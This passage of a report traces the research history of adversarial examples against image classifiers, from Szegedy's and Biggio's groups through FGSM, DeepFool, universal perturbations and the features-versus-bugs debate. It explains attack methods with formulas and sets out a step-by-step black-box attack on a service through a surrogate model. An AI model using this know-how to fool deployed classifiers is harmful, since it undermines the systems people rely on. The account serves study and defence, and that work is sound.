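The constant c sets how much weight the size of the change has relative to the loss. If c is very large, the best solution is to leave the image alone. If c is close to zero, the attack pays no attention to size. The group solved the problem for different values of c to find one that gave a small perturbation and still produced the label l. (Their paper speaks of the minimum c that works, which does not fit the formula as printed. Carlini and Wagner restate the aim as finding the c that yields the closest adversarial example.)

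For each c they used L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses the gradients at recent steps to estimate how the function curves, then chooses the next step accordingly. A neural network's loss has many local minima, so the method finds a close adversarial example but not necessarily the closest.

They report that for every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. They made AlexNet label a varied set of photographs "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average distortion was about 0.0065 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an image file. They also fooled a car detector built on a network of about a billion parameters, which had been trained on some ten million unlabeled YouTube images.

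Most of the measurements came from much smaller networks trained on MNIST. The group measured distortion as the square root of the average squared change per pixel. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, which misclassified 1.64 per cent of test digits, an average distortion of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise reduced accuracy far less. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 17 times as large, made the digits barely readable to people, but about half still received the right label.

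Szegedy and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" of improbable inputs, which a directed search can reach but random sampling will almost never hit. They also reported that the attack fooled three linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, with average distortions between 0.062 and 0.14. This suggests that depth is not the only cause. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that people had often taken the result for a flaw specific to deep networks, although linear classifiers share it.

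The group also tried training on adversarial examples, which they compared to hard-negative mining, the computer vision practice of training a model further on images it gets wrong. A small MNIST network trained this way made errors on fewer than 1.2 per cent of unaltered test digits, compared with 1.6 per cent for a network of the same size with ordinary regularisation and about 1.3 per cent with dropout, another method of preventing overfitting. The gain appeared only when they also generated perturbations for the outputs of the hidden layers. Shalizi doubted whether such training removed the adversarial examples or only moved them around. L-BFGS was also slow, and Serban and colleagues judge that this made the approach almost impossible on large datasets.

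### One network's adversarial examples on another

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made for one network would also fool others, or only exploited accidents of that network's training. They made adversarial examples for each of several MNIST classifiers and gave them to the other classifiers. The table shows the percentage of images that each classifier got wrong, for five of their six classifiers. "Weak" and "strong" refer to weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training.

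| Examples made for | Linear, weak decay | Two layers of 100 | Two layers of 200 | Autoencoder | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 100 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, strong decay | 71.9 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
| Two layers of 100 | 28.9 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
| Two layers of 200 | 38.2 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
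| Random noise | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Random noise | 15.6 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

The autoencoder in the table is a classifier on top of a layer that had first learned to reconstruct its input.

Szegedy and colleagues write that "a relatively large fraction" of the examples transferred, which overstates the result for some of these pairs. Between the two networks with two hidden layers, the rates were 6.6 and 20.3 per cent. These rates are still well above chance, since larger random noise caused no errors in either network. The high rates in the second row come from a linear classifier that needed more than twice as much distortion to fool, so the size of the change may explain part of the difference. It cannot explain all of it, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 produced only 4 or 5 per cent errors in the same two networks.

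The group also tested whether adversarial examples depended on the specific training images. They split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images, then trained two networks with different architectures on the first half and a third network on the second. All three misclassified about 2 per cent of test digits. Adversarial examples made for one network were still hard for the others to classify, even when the two networks shared no training images. The group found this the most surprising of their transfer results. It suggests that the weakness comes from something the networks share, perhaps the data distribution or the way they learn from it, and that an attacker might exploit it without seeing the target network.

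All these figures are for digit classifiers with at most two hidden layers. The paper has only preliminary, qualitative evidence that convolutional networks such as AlexNet may behave similarly.

Biggio and colleagues had shown a different kind of transfer in September. They trained their surrogate to imitate the target, using the labels it assigned and the same learning algorithm. The networks in the later paper were trained separately on the true labels, and some had different architectures. Biggio and colleagues' result matters to an attacker who can query a detector, and security researchers later used the same approach against online services. The later paper's result was harder to explain, because nobody had tried to make the networks alike.

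### Smallest change or lowest score

The two attacks use similar optimization methods. Biggio and colleagues had listed L-BFGS as a possible method but chose plain gradient descent. The attacks have different objectives. Biggio and Roli call the security group's search for the lowest score a maximum-confidence attack and the other group's search for the smallest change a minimum-distance attack.

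The linear classifier from the beginning of this report, with weights (1, −2, 2, −1) and a constant of 0.8, shows the effect. It gives the image (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9) a score of 0.5 and therefore the label A. The smallest change in L2 that reaches the boundary alters the pixels by −0.05, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.05. This change has a size of 0.16 and brings the score to zero, so a slightly larger change in the same direction yields the label B. An attacker who uses an L2 budget of 0.3 in that direction reaches a score of −0.45. If the defender then moves the threshold from 0 to −0.1, an image that barely crossed the old boundary is labeled A again, while the image with a score of −0.45 is still labeled B.

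This is one reason Biggio and Roli think minimum-distance attacks are unsuited to testing security. Another is that a defender can't use an average of minimum distances to determine how far performance may fall under a given attack budget, since some inputs may be far easier to attack than the average. Biggio and Roli would instead run the attack with larger and larger budgets and plot how often it succeeds. A defender can read how far performance may fall under any given budget from this graph, which they call a security evaluation curve.

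That second criticism applies more to the averages Szegedy and colleagues published than to their method. A tester who records the smallest successful change for every input can produce the same curve by counting how many of those changes fall within each budget, at least when the attacker knows the model.

The choice between minimal changes and high-confidence examples matters more when the attacker has only a surrogate model. An input that barely crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may well not cross the target's, while one that goes far past it is more likely to. Biggio and Roli say that high-confidence examples transfer better for this reason. They also point out that Carlini and Wagner later used such examples to break defences that had withstood minimal changes. Szegedy and colleagues had no particular attacker in mind. They wanted to know how close a misclassified input could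 be to an ordinary image, so they looked for the smallest change.

### Who was first

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples". Some surveys, including one by Serban and colleagues, also credit them with being the first to discover the phenomenon, but researchers had been altering inputs to fool trained classifiers for about a decade, and Biggio and colleagues had already published a gradient attack on neural networks.

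*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) makes a narrower claim, that the December paper's attack was the first on deep neural networks that classify images. The September paper doesn't contradict this. Its neural networks had one hidden layer and took keyword counts as input, and its only images were digits, which it used to attack a linear classifier. Only the December paper showed that a change too small to see could make a network misclassify a photograph. This result drew many researchers to the subject.

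Biggio and Roli overstate the priority of their 2013 paper on one point. They write that it contained the first adversarial examples on MNIST digits against nonlinear algorithms, and Biggio says in his keynote that the digit classifier used an RBF kernel. According to the paper, the kernel was linear. Its attacks on nonlinear classifiers all used PDF files, so the December paper has the better claim to the first attack on a nonlinear digit classifier.

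Their claim to the first experiment on transfer is stronger, and they limit it to cases where the attacker and target train the same algorithm on different data. The surrogate experiment came three months before Szegedy and colleagues' transfer results. Transfer between different architectures, and between networks trained independently of each other, first appears in the later paper.

Biggio and Roli also drew up a timeline that sets work on the security of learning systems beside work on deep networks and connects related findings. It is useful for tracing ideas that appeared twice, such as attacks through surrogate models and repeated gradient steps projected back into the permitted region. Both men co-wrote the September paper, so the timeline is a participants' account. They date papers by peer-reviewed conference or journal publication, which puts Szegedy and colleagues in 2014, when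 they presented at ICLR. Their preprint dates from 21 December 2013, so the two papers first appeared three months apart. Biggio and Roli also trace minimum-distance evasion of linear classifiers to spam research from 2004 and 2005, so by their account neither group invented the formulation that deep learning researchers made famous.

Each side acknowledges the other, in somewhat different tones. In talk slides, Goodfellow (2017), who co-wrote the December paper, listed the spam work of Dalvi and colleagues first, then Biggio's paper with the note "fool neural nets", and then his own group's paper. Biggio and Roli wrote in 2017 of a "parallel discovery" from different premises. By 2025, Biggio was writing in his slides that the deep learning researchers had "independently re-discovered" adversarial examples.

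There is little reason to doubt that the two discoveries were independent. When Shalizi presented the paper by Szegedy and colleagues to his reading group on 13 November 2014, he asked what adversarial examples would look like for other kinds of classifier. In his slides, he suggested that someone try the experiment on a support vector machine. Biggio and colleagues had published that experiment at a machine learning conference fourteen months earlier.

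Researchers disagree about when the field began partly because they define it differently. Biggio and Roli are right that the study of attacks on learning systems is much older than 2014, since it already had workshops, a taxonomy and defences by then. But most of the large body of research on attacks on deep networks descends from the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, and many of the people doing that research knew nothing of the earlier work.

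Both groups later won recognition from machine learning conferences. In 2022 ICML gave its Test of Time award to Biggio, Nelson and Laskov for their 2012 paper *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which is about tampering with training data but already used gradients to find the most harmful input. AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022) reports that the committee considered it one of the earliest and most influential papers on poisoning. Two years later ICLR (2024) made the paper by Szegedy and colleagues the runner-up for its first Test of Time award, behind a paper on generative models. The programme chairs wrote that its idea "helped spawn the area of adversarial attacks". Biggio and Roli had set out to correct a similar account of the field's history.

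## Machine learning and vision researchers look for the cause, 2014 to 2019

Szegedy and colleagues had only a tentative explanation for adversarial examples, and their attack needed many gradient computations. In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues published a different explanation and an attack that needed only one gradient computation. This made the subject much easier to study. Trained networks were by then free to download, several groups published their attack code, and anyone with a computer could test an idea about adversarial examples on thousands of images.

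### One step along the gradient

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, follows from a straight-line approximation. Let J(x) be the loss on image x with its correct label y, and let gᵢ be the rate at which the loss changes with input i. For a small perturbation η,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + Σᵢ gᵢηᵢ

The attacker wants to make the sum as large as possible without changing any input by more than ε. Each term contains only one ηᵢ, so the attacker can choose them one at a time, taking +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. The altered image is therefore

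x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

and the loss rises by about ε Σ|gᵢ|. The attack on the four-pixel classifier, which moved every pixel by 0.1 according to the sign of its weight, was this method with ε = 0.1. For a linear classifier with two labels, no other perturbation within the same L-infinity budget does more damage. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a single step may do less than the formula predicts.

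Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a softmax classifier with no hidden layer and on maxout networks, whose units each return the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

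The networks gave their wrong answers with near certainty. The MNIST changes are easy to see, however, since 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defended changes of this size, arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper and that people read the altered digits easily. For ImageNet, they showed that a change of 0.007 per input, about the smallest step an image file can record, changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph, but they gave no error rate.

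### Why small changes add up

The explanation behind the attack is that networks are too linear. If a linear classifier has n inputs and its average weight has size m, a change of ε per input in the worst direction moves the score by ε·m·n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 8/255 per input, the score moves by

(8/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 47

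If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the contributions cancel. When all the weights have the same size, the typical shift is ε·m·√n, or about 0.12. Both perturbations change every input by the same amount, but the first has nearly 400 times the effect of the random one.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks inherit this weakness because their designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Designers also tune older kinds of network to stay out of the flat regions of their output. Those flat regions had stalled Biggio and colleagues' gradient attack on a small malware detector in 2013.

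The calculation is incomplete, because an ordinary image's score is also a sum of 150,528 terms. Suppose that each input of an image with label A differs from the midpoint between the two labels by d, always in the direction that raises the score. The image's score is then d·m·n. If d is 0.5, the score is about 753 and a shift of 47 does not change the label. If d is 0.01, the score is about 15 and the same shift reverses the label. The score and the shift both grow in proportion to n, so the attack works whenever ε exceeds d, regardless of the number of inputs. A large n matters because a classifier can then be accurate even when d is small, as long as the random variation in the pixels averages out. Linearity therefore explains why a classifier that relies on many faint cues is vulnerable, but not why it would come to rely on them.

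Goodfellow and colleagues found more evidence for their view when they moved one handwritten digit further and further in the direction of the gradient's sign. The network's scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. This fits a broad region of adversarial examples better than the small pockets Szegedy and colleagues had proposed. Linearity might also explain why different models often agree on the wrong label. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example made for the maxout network, they gave it the same label 84.6 per cent of the time. For the maxout network and a much less linear RBF network, the figure was 54.3 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks trained on the same task partly resemble the same linear classifier, though they conceded that this did not explain every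 shared mistake.

They also tested two other ideas. The first was that each network has its own quirks, which averaging several networks would remove, but an average of twelve still misclassified 91.1 per cent of the examples made to fool it. The second was that a generative model, which learns what the inputs look like as well as how to label them, would resist such examples, but the one they tried had an error rate of 97.5 per cent.

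The RBF network misclassified 55.4 per cent of the adversarial examples, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 per cent. Deeper RBF networks were very hard to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues suspected a general conflict between making a model easy to optimise and making it hard to fool.

### Confident labels for unrecognisable images

In the same month, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) reported the converse problem in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, which they presented at the CVPR vision conference in 2015. They searched for images that a network would label with great confidence, rather than altering photographs that a person would recognise. They had hoped the images would look like the objects named in the labels, but most looked like static or abstract patterns.

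Nguyen and colleagues mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. It stores the best image found so far for each label. In each round, it randomly changes a stored image and runs the network on the result. The new image replaces the stored image for any label on which it scores higher. They represented images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel changes independently, which produces something like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated shapes.

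On MNIST, both encodings soon produced unrecognisable images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence. On ImageNet, which was harder, the static images from the direct encoding had a median confidence of only 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the thousand labels had an image scoring at least 99 per cent. With the indirect encoding, the median reached 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations, close to the figure for real photographs.

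These patterns often contained a fragment of the object. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had orange shapes on blue. Many patterns repeated the fragment, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the network relied more on local details than on an object's overall structure. Different networks had some of these details in common. AlexNet gave 20.7 per cent of the images evolved for GoogLeNet the same label as GoogLeNet did.

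They attributed the result to how a classifier divides up its inputs. It has to assign every possible image to one of its labels, so the region labelled "starfish" extends far beyond images that resemble a starfish. The classifier labels an image deep inside that region with high confidence, even if the training data contained nothing like it.

Retraining with an extra label for fooling images did not help on MNIST, even after fifteen rounds. On ImageNet, it reduced the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent, partly because the network learned to recognise the style of the image generator. The retrained network also labelled 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of generator as fooling images.

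Goodfellow and colleagues replied in an appendix that evolutionary search was unnecessary, at least for small images. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, and it recognised a digit with more than 50 per cent confidence in 98.35 per cent of them. A softmax classifier did so for 59.8 per cent, and an RBF network for none. This agrees with the linear account, since a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data. But most of the noise images received one of a few labels, and Nguyen and colleagues had done something harder by finding an image for each label they chose. Goodfellow and colleagues could do this on CIFAR-10 by adding one gradient step to the noise, which succeeded in an average of 75.3 per cent of attempts. They acknowledged that ImageNet might need more than this.

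A fooling image differs from the usual adversarial example because it is not an altered version of another image and has no correct label. It shows that a network's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input belongs to any of its classes.

### Measuring the distance to the nearest wrong label

Vision researchers also wanted to compare networks by how large a change each could withstand. The fast gradient sign method was quick but often changed images much more than necessary to fool a network. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which appeared at CVPR in 2016, introduced a more precise method for estimating the smallest change needed.

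For a linear classifier with score f(x) and weights w, the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary is

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

For the four-pixel image, this means adding −0.05 times each weight to the corresponding pixel, which requires no search. For a deep network, DeepFool replaces the score with its straight-line approximation at the current image and takes the step that would reach the boundary if the approximation were exact. It repeats this until the label changes, then enlarges the total change by 2 per cent to make sure the image has crossed the boundary.

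With more than two labels, DeepFool first estimates which boundary is nearest. For each rival label, it divides the gap between that label's score and the current label's score by the length of the difference between the two scores' gradients. Suppose a network scores a picture 5 for "whale", 4 for "turtle" and 3 for "boat", and the gradient difference has length 2 for "turtle" and 10 for "boat". The estimated distances are 1/2 = 0.5 to the "turtle" boundary and 2/10 = 0.2 to the "boat" boundary, so DeepFool steps towards "boat" even though "turtle" has the higher score.

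The table gives the average perturbation size as a fraction of image size, both in L2, with the time per image in brackets. The ImageNet times are from a graphics processor and the others from a laptop.

| Network and images | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
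| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (0.51 s) | 0.035 (0.05 s) | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.8 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | – |

On GoogLeNet, DeepFool needed a change with an L2 size about 0.2 per cent of the image's, some 25 times smaller than the change the fast gradient sign method needed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older attack, which limits the change to each pixel and does not try to keep the L2 size small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also gave it the same limit, ε, for every image, chosen so that it fooled the network on 90 per cent of them. DeepFool's advantage over Szegedy and colleagues' method, which does minimise L2 size, was mostly speed. Each DeepFool step moves towards the boundary estimated to be nearest at that point, which may not lead to the smallest perturbation, so its results are upper limits on the true distance.

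### One perturbation for most images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (CVPR 2017) describes how to build a single perturbation that works on most images. The algorithm goes through a set of images, adding the current perturbation to each. If the network still gives an image its original label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that alters the label, then adds that change to the perturbation. Whenever the perturbation exceeds the budget, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest perturbation within the budget.

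The researchers used 10,000 training images to build one perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. On 50,000 other images, the perturbations changed from 77.8 per cent (VGG-19) to 93.7 per cent (VGG-F) of the predicted labels. These rates include labels that were already wrong, so they are not error rates. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation built from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30 per cent of the labels.

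The perturbations also worked on other networks, though less well. The one computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53 per cent of the labels on each of the other five networks, while the one for GoogLeNet changed between 39 and 46 per cent. An attacker could therefore compute a perturbation once and add it to any image without further access to the target network.

In a linear classifier with two labels, the shortest way to the boundary has the same direction for every image on the same side. If these directions were unrelated in a deep network, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise that fools the network, which is ten times the size of the universal perturbations the researchers found. They computed the shortest way to the boundary for many images and discovered that most of the directions lie close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the images have.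 A random perturbation from the space spanned by the 100 main directions changed nearly 38 per cent of the labels on new images, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary random perturbation of the same size and 85 per cent for the universal perturbation of that size.

These results support the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point in space. The results also show that a deep network is not simply a linear classifier, because it has many such directions instead of one. They do not explain why training produces boundaries with so much in common.

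### Cues that people do not see

By 2019 researchers had proposed several other explanations. Some blamed overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of its training set. Others blamed the geometry of spaces with many dimensions, where most of a region can lie close to its edge, so that even an accurate classifier may have an error near almost every input. In both explanations, adversarial examples are a kind of malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that networks make these errors because they have learned something true about the data. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) contrasted this explanation with the earlier ones based on high dimensions and local linearity.

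They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

- useful: E[y · f(x)] > 0
- robustly useful: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

E is the average over the data. A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition. The sum over 150,528 pixels with d = 0.01 is an example, because it predicts the label well but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor a cat's ears over a faint pattern that predicts "cat" equally well.

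To test whether such features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used it to make a new training set. For each training image, they picked a wrong label, altered the image slightly until the network gave that label, and saved the altered image with it. To a person, almost every image in the new set looks mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

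The second network did far better than chance, which it could not have done if the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network. The "fixed" version of the experiment gives every image of one class the same wrong label.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
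| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative, despite its lower numbers. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns from the visible dog will call real dogs cats and score close to zero, while one that learns from the added perturbation will classify real cats correctly.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they kept mainly the features used by a network that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). A network trained on these images in the ordinary way had some resistance to attack. Since only the data had changed, the architecture and the training method could not be the whole cause of the vulnerability.

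This account also explains transfer. Networks trained on the same kind of data learn similar non-robust features, so altering such a feature fools them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-label set they had made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from this set, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture.

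### Bugs as well as features

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) introduced them in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, and the original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out a flaw in the random-label version. An attack that pushes a picture towards "cat" may add a faint trace of the features that people use to recognise cats. When the wrong labels are random, the rest of the picture has no consistent relation to the label, so a network can learn from this trace. Goh attributed at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy to the trace. The team replied that they had designed the fixed-label version to rule this out, because a network that relied on the visible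 content there would learn to give the wrong label.

A separate comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), showed that the definition is too loose, because it includes a robust, useful feature combined with a fragile, useless signal. The team accepted this, but argued that such combinations could not explain their results. An attack would reverse only the useless part, and the new network would still associate the robust part with the wrong label.

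*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) posed the most serious challenge. Nakkiran made adversarial examples for one network while requiring ten others, trained in the same way from different random starting points, to keep giving the correct label. He then repeated the fixed-label experiment on CIFAR-10, shifting every label to the next class. The table compares his attack with an ordinary one that takes repeated gradient steps. "Shifted labels" are the wrong labels in the training set, which a network will give if it learns from what people see in the pictures.

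| Attack used to alter the images | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His examples were bugs, because although they fooled the original network about 99 per cent of the time, they hardly transferred to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about the true classes.

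Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features to learn. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But when a deep network had been trained until it fitted nearly all the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, so overfitting to the wrong labels had caused the weakness.

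Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from features, and that fixing bugs would therefore not make the problem disappear. This claim is weaker than the title of the original paper, but the relabelling experiment supports it. They added that Nakkiran's examples strengthened the link between features and transfer, since the examples from which networks learned nothing also failed to transfer. Their claim that networks trained on the fixed-label set follow the hidden cues more than the visible ones was less convincing. Nakkiran's results for the ordinary L2 attack agree with it, but those for the ordinary L-infinity attack show the opposite.

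Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to count how many adversarial examples are of each kind. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and measured how much the copies' average output changed when an attack altered an image. If it barely changed, they classed the example as a bug of the attacked network. With their loosest threshold, 39.6 per cent of successful examples against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network counted as bugs at a budget of 3/255, 14.5 per cent at 5/255 and 0.2 per cent at 8/255. For an adversarially trained network, the share at 8/255 was 36.6 per cent.

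Crawford and colleagues also found that bugs were easier to undo. When they randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured images altered by Nakkiran's method, about 86 per cent regained their original label. Images from an ordinary attack kept the wrong label about 95 per cent of the time. A training method that penalises abrupt changes in the loss as the weights vary reduced the share of bugs at a perturbation size of 3/255 from 39.6 to 16.2 per cent, but did not increase the size of the change needed to alter the features.

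These figures assume that whatever several copies of a network have in common is a feature of the data, so a genuine cue that only one copy learned would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues accept that there is probably no sharp line between features and bugs, and that their assumption will fail for some architectures and datasets. Nakkiran had raised a more basic objection in 2019, when he argued that the original definition was vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it.

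Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiment with rebuilt images. The network trained on them kept 42.2 per cent accuracy under attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7 per cent for an ordinary network. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0 per cent, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6 per cent. Ang Li and colleagues had argued in 2023 that such a gap means robust features alone are not enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues disagree and attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the rebuilt images.

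Researchers also don't know whether a network could ignore the fragile cues without becoming less accurate on ordinary images. In the 2026 experiments, the ordinary network labelled 94.1 per cent of unaltered images correctly and the adversarially trained one 87.8 per cent. Ilyas and colleagues found that in one simple mathematical model, a classifier must lose some accuracy to become more robust. But in a very similar model, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, though ordinary training does not find it.

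## Security researchers turn to deep networks, 2015 to 2017

In November 2015 a group led from Pennsylvania State University and sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory released two papers that treated deep networks as systems to attack and defend. In 2016 the paper describing an attack appeared at the first IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy, and the paper describing a defence appeared at the older IEEE symposium in the United States. Other security researchers also studied the subject, including a group that used eyeglasses to fool face recognition.

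In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues began with a threat model, as security papers usually do. They ranked attackers by goal and by knowledge. The goals ranged from lowering the network's confidence to making it assign a particular wrong label to a particular input. The strongest attacker has the network and its training data. Others have only the network, or can only collect similar data, or can only submit inputs and read the answers, which the group compared to a chosen-plaintext attack on a cipher. The weakest sees pairs of inputs and outputs but cannot choose them. The group's first attack required the network's architecture and parameters, but within a few months they had one that needed only the network's answers to inputs they submitted.

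### Changing a few pixels completely

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel slightly. Papernot and colleagues wanted to change as few input features as possible, each by as much as necessary. They thought this would make attacks easier on inputs such as malware, which an attacker cannot adjust as freely as an image.

Earlier attacks used the gradient of the loss, which gives one number per pixel. Papernot and colleagues computed the derivative of every output with respect to every input, which gives one number per pixel for each label. The attacker can then see separately how a pixel affects the label they want and how it affects all the others. If Fⱼ is the network's output for label j and t is the label the attacker wants, pixel i receives the score

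S(i) = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|, summing over every label j except t

A pixel's score is zero unless raising the pixel increases the output for t and decreases the sum of the other outputs. The group called the set of scores an adversarial saliency map. The attack changes the pixel with the highest score, recomputes the map and repeats until the network gives the label t or the budget runs out.

Very few single pixels met both conditions, so in practice the attack searched for pairs of pixels that met them together. Suppose that raising one pixel by one unit increases the output for t by 5 and the others by 0.1, while raising a second pixel by one unit decreases the output for t by 0.5 and the others by 6. Each pixel fails one condition, but raising both increases the output for t by 4.5 and decreases the others by 5.9, giving the pair a score of about 26.6.

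The group tested the attack on a network for MNIST digits. They tried to turn each of 30,000 images into all nine wrong digits, which made 270,000 attempts. The attack set each selected pixel to its maximum value and could change up to 14.5 per cent of the 784 pixels. It produced the chosen label 97.10 per cent of the time, and the successful examples changed 4.02 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 32. The hardest labels to produce were 1 and 7, perhaps because those digits contain so little ink and the attack could only add it. A version that removed ink instead worked only 64.7 per cent of the time.

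These changes are easy to see, so the group asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk whether they could still read the digits. Participants correctly identified 95.3 per cent of the unaltered digits and about 90 per cent of the altered ones in which the attack had changed no more than 14.29 per cent of the pixels. When the attack had changed more, they identified 71 per cent. The group also noticed that neighbouring pixels always differed more in the altered images than in the originals, which would make the altered images easy to detect, but it had no reason to think this would hold for other kinds of input.

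The method also scaled so badly that Carlini and Wagner could not run it on ImageNet, where an image has 268,203 input values and comparing all pairs of them takes about 2³⁶ operations at every step. Without the search for pairs, the method rarely succeeded.

### Attacking a service through a copy

The transfer that Szegedy and colleagues had found offered a way to attack a network with secret parameters, but the attacker would need a large labelled training set. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, a paper that Ian Goodfellow co-wrote, made the target supply the labels. Their attacker sees only the label that the target gives to each input, without any scores, and proceeds as follows:

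1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a plausible design for the surrogate, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send the inputs to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the surrogate on the labelled inputs.
5. From each input x, make a new one, x + λ · sign(∂F_y/∂x), where y is the target's label for x and F_y is the surrogate's output for that label. Add the new inputs to the collection and go back to step 3.

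After several rounds, the attacker runs the fast gradient sign method on the surrogate and sends the results to the target.

The fifth step, which was new, makes a copy of each input and moves it by a distance λ in a direction in which the surrogate's output changes quickly. The next round of queries collects the target's outputs for these copies, which need not look like real digits. When the group used random noise to choose new inputs instead, the surrogates failed to learn. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 initial inputs require 6,400 queries after six rounds. To reduce the number of queries, the group extended only a random selection of inputs in the later rounds. In one test, ten rounds took 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

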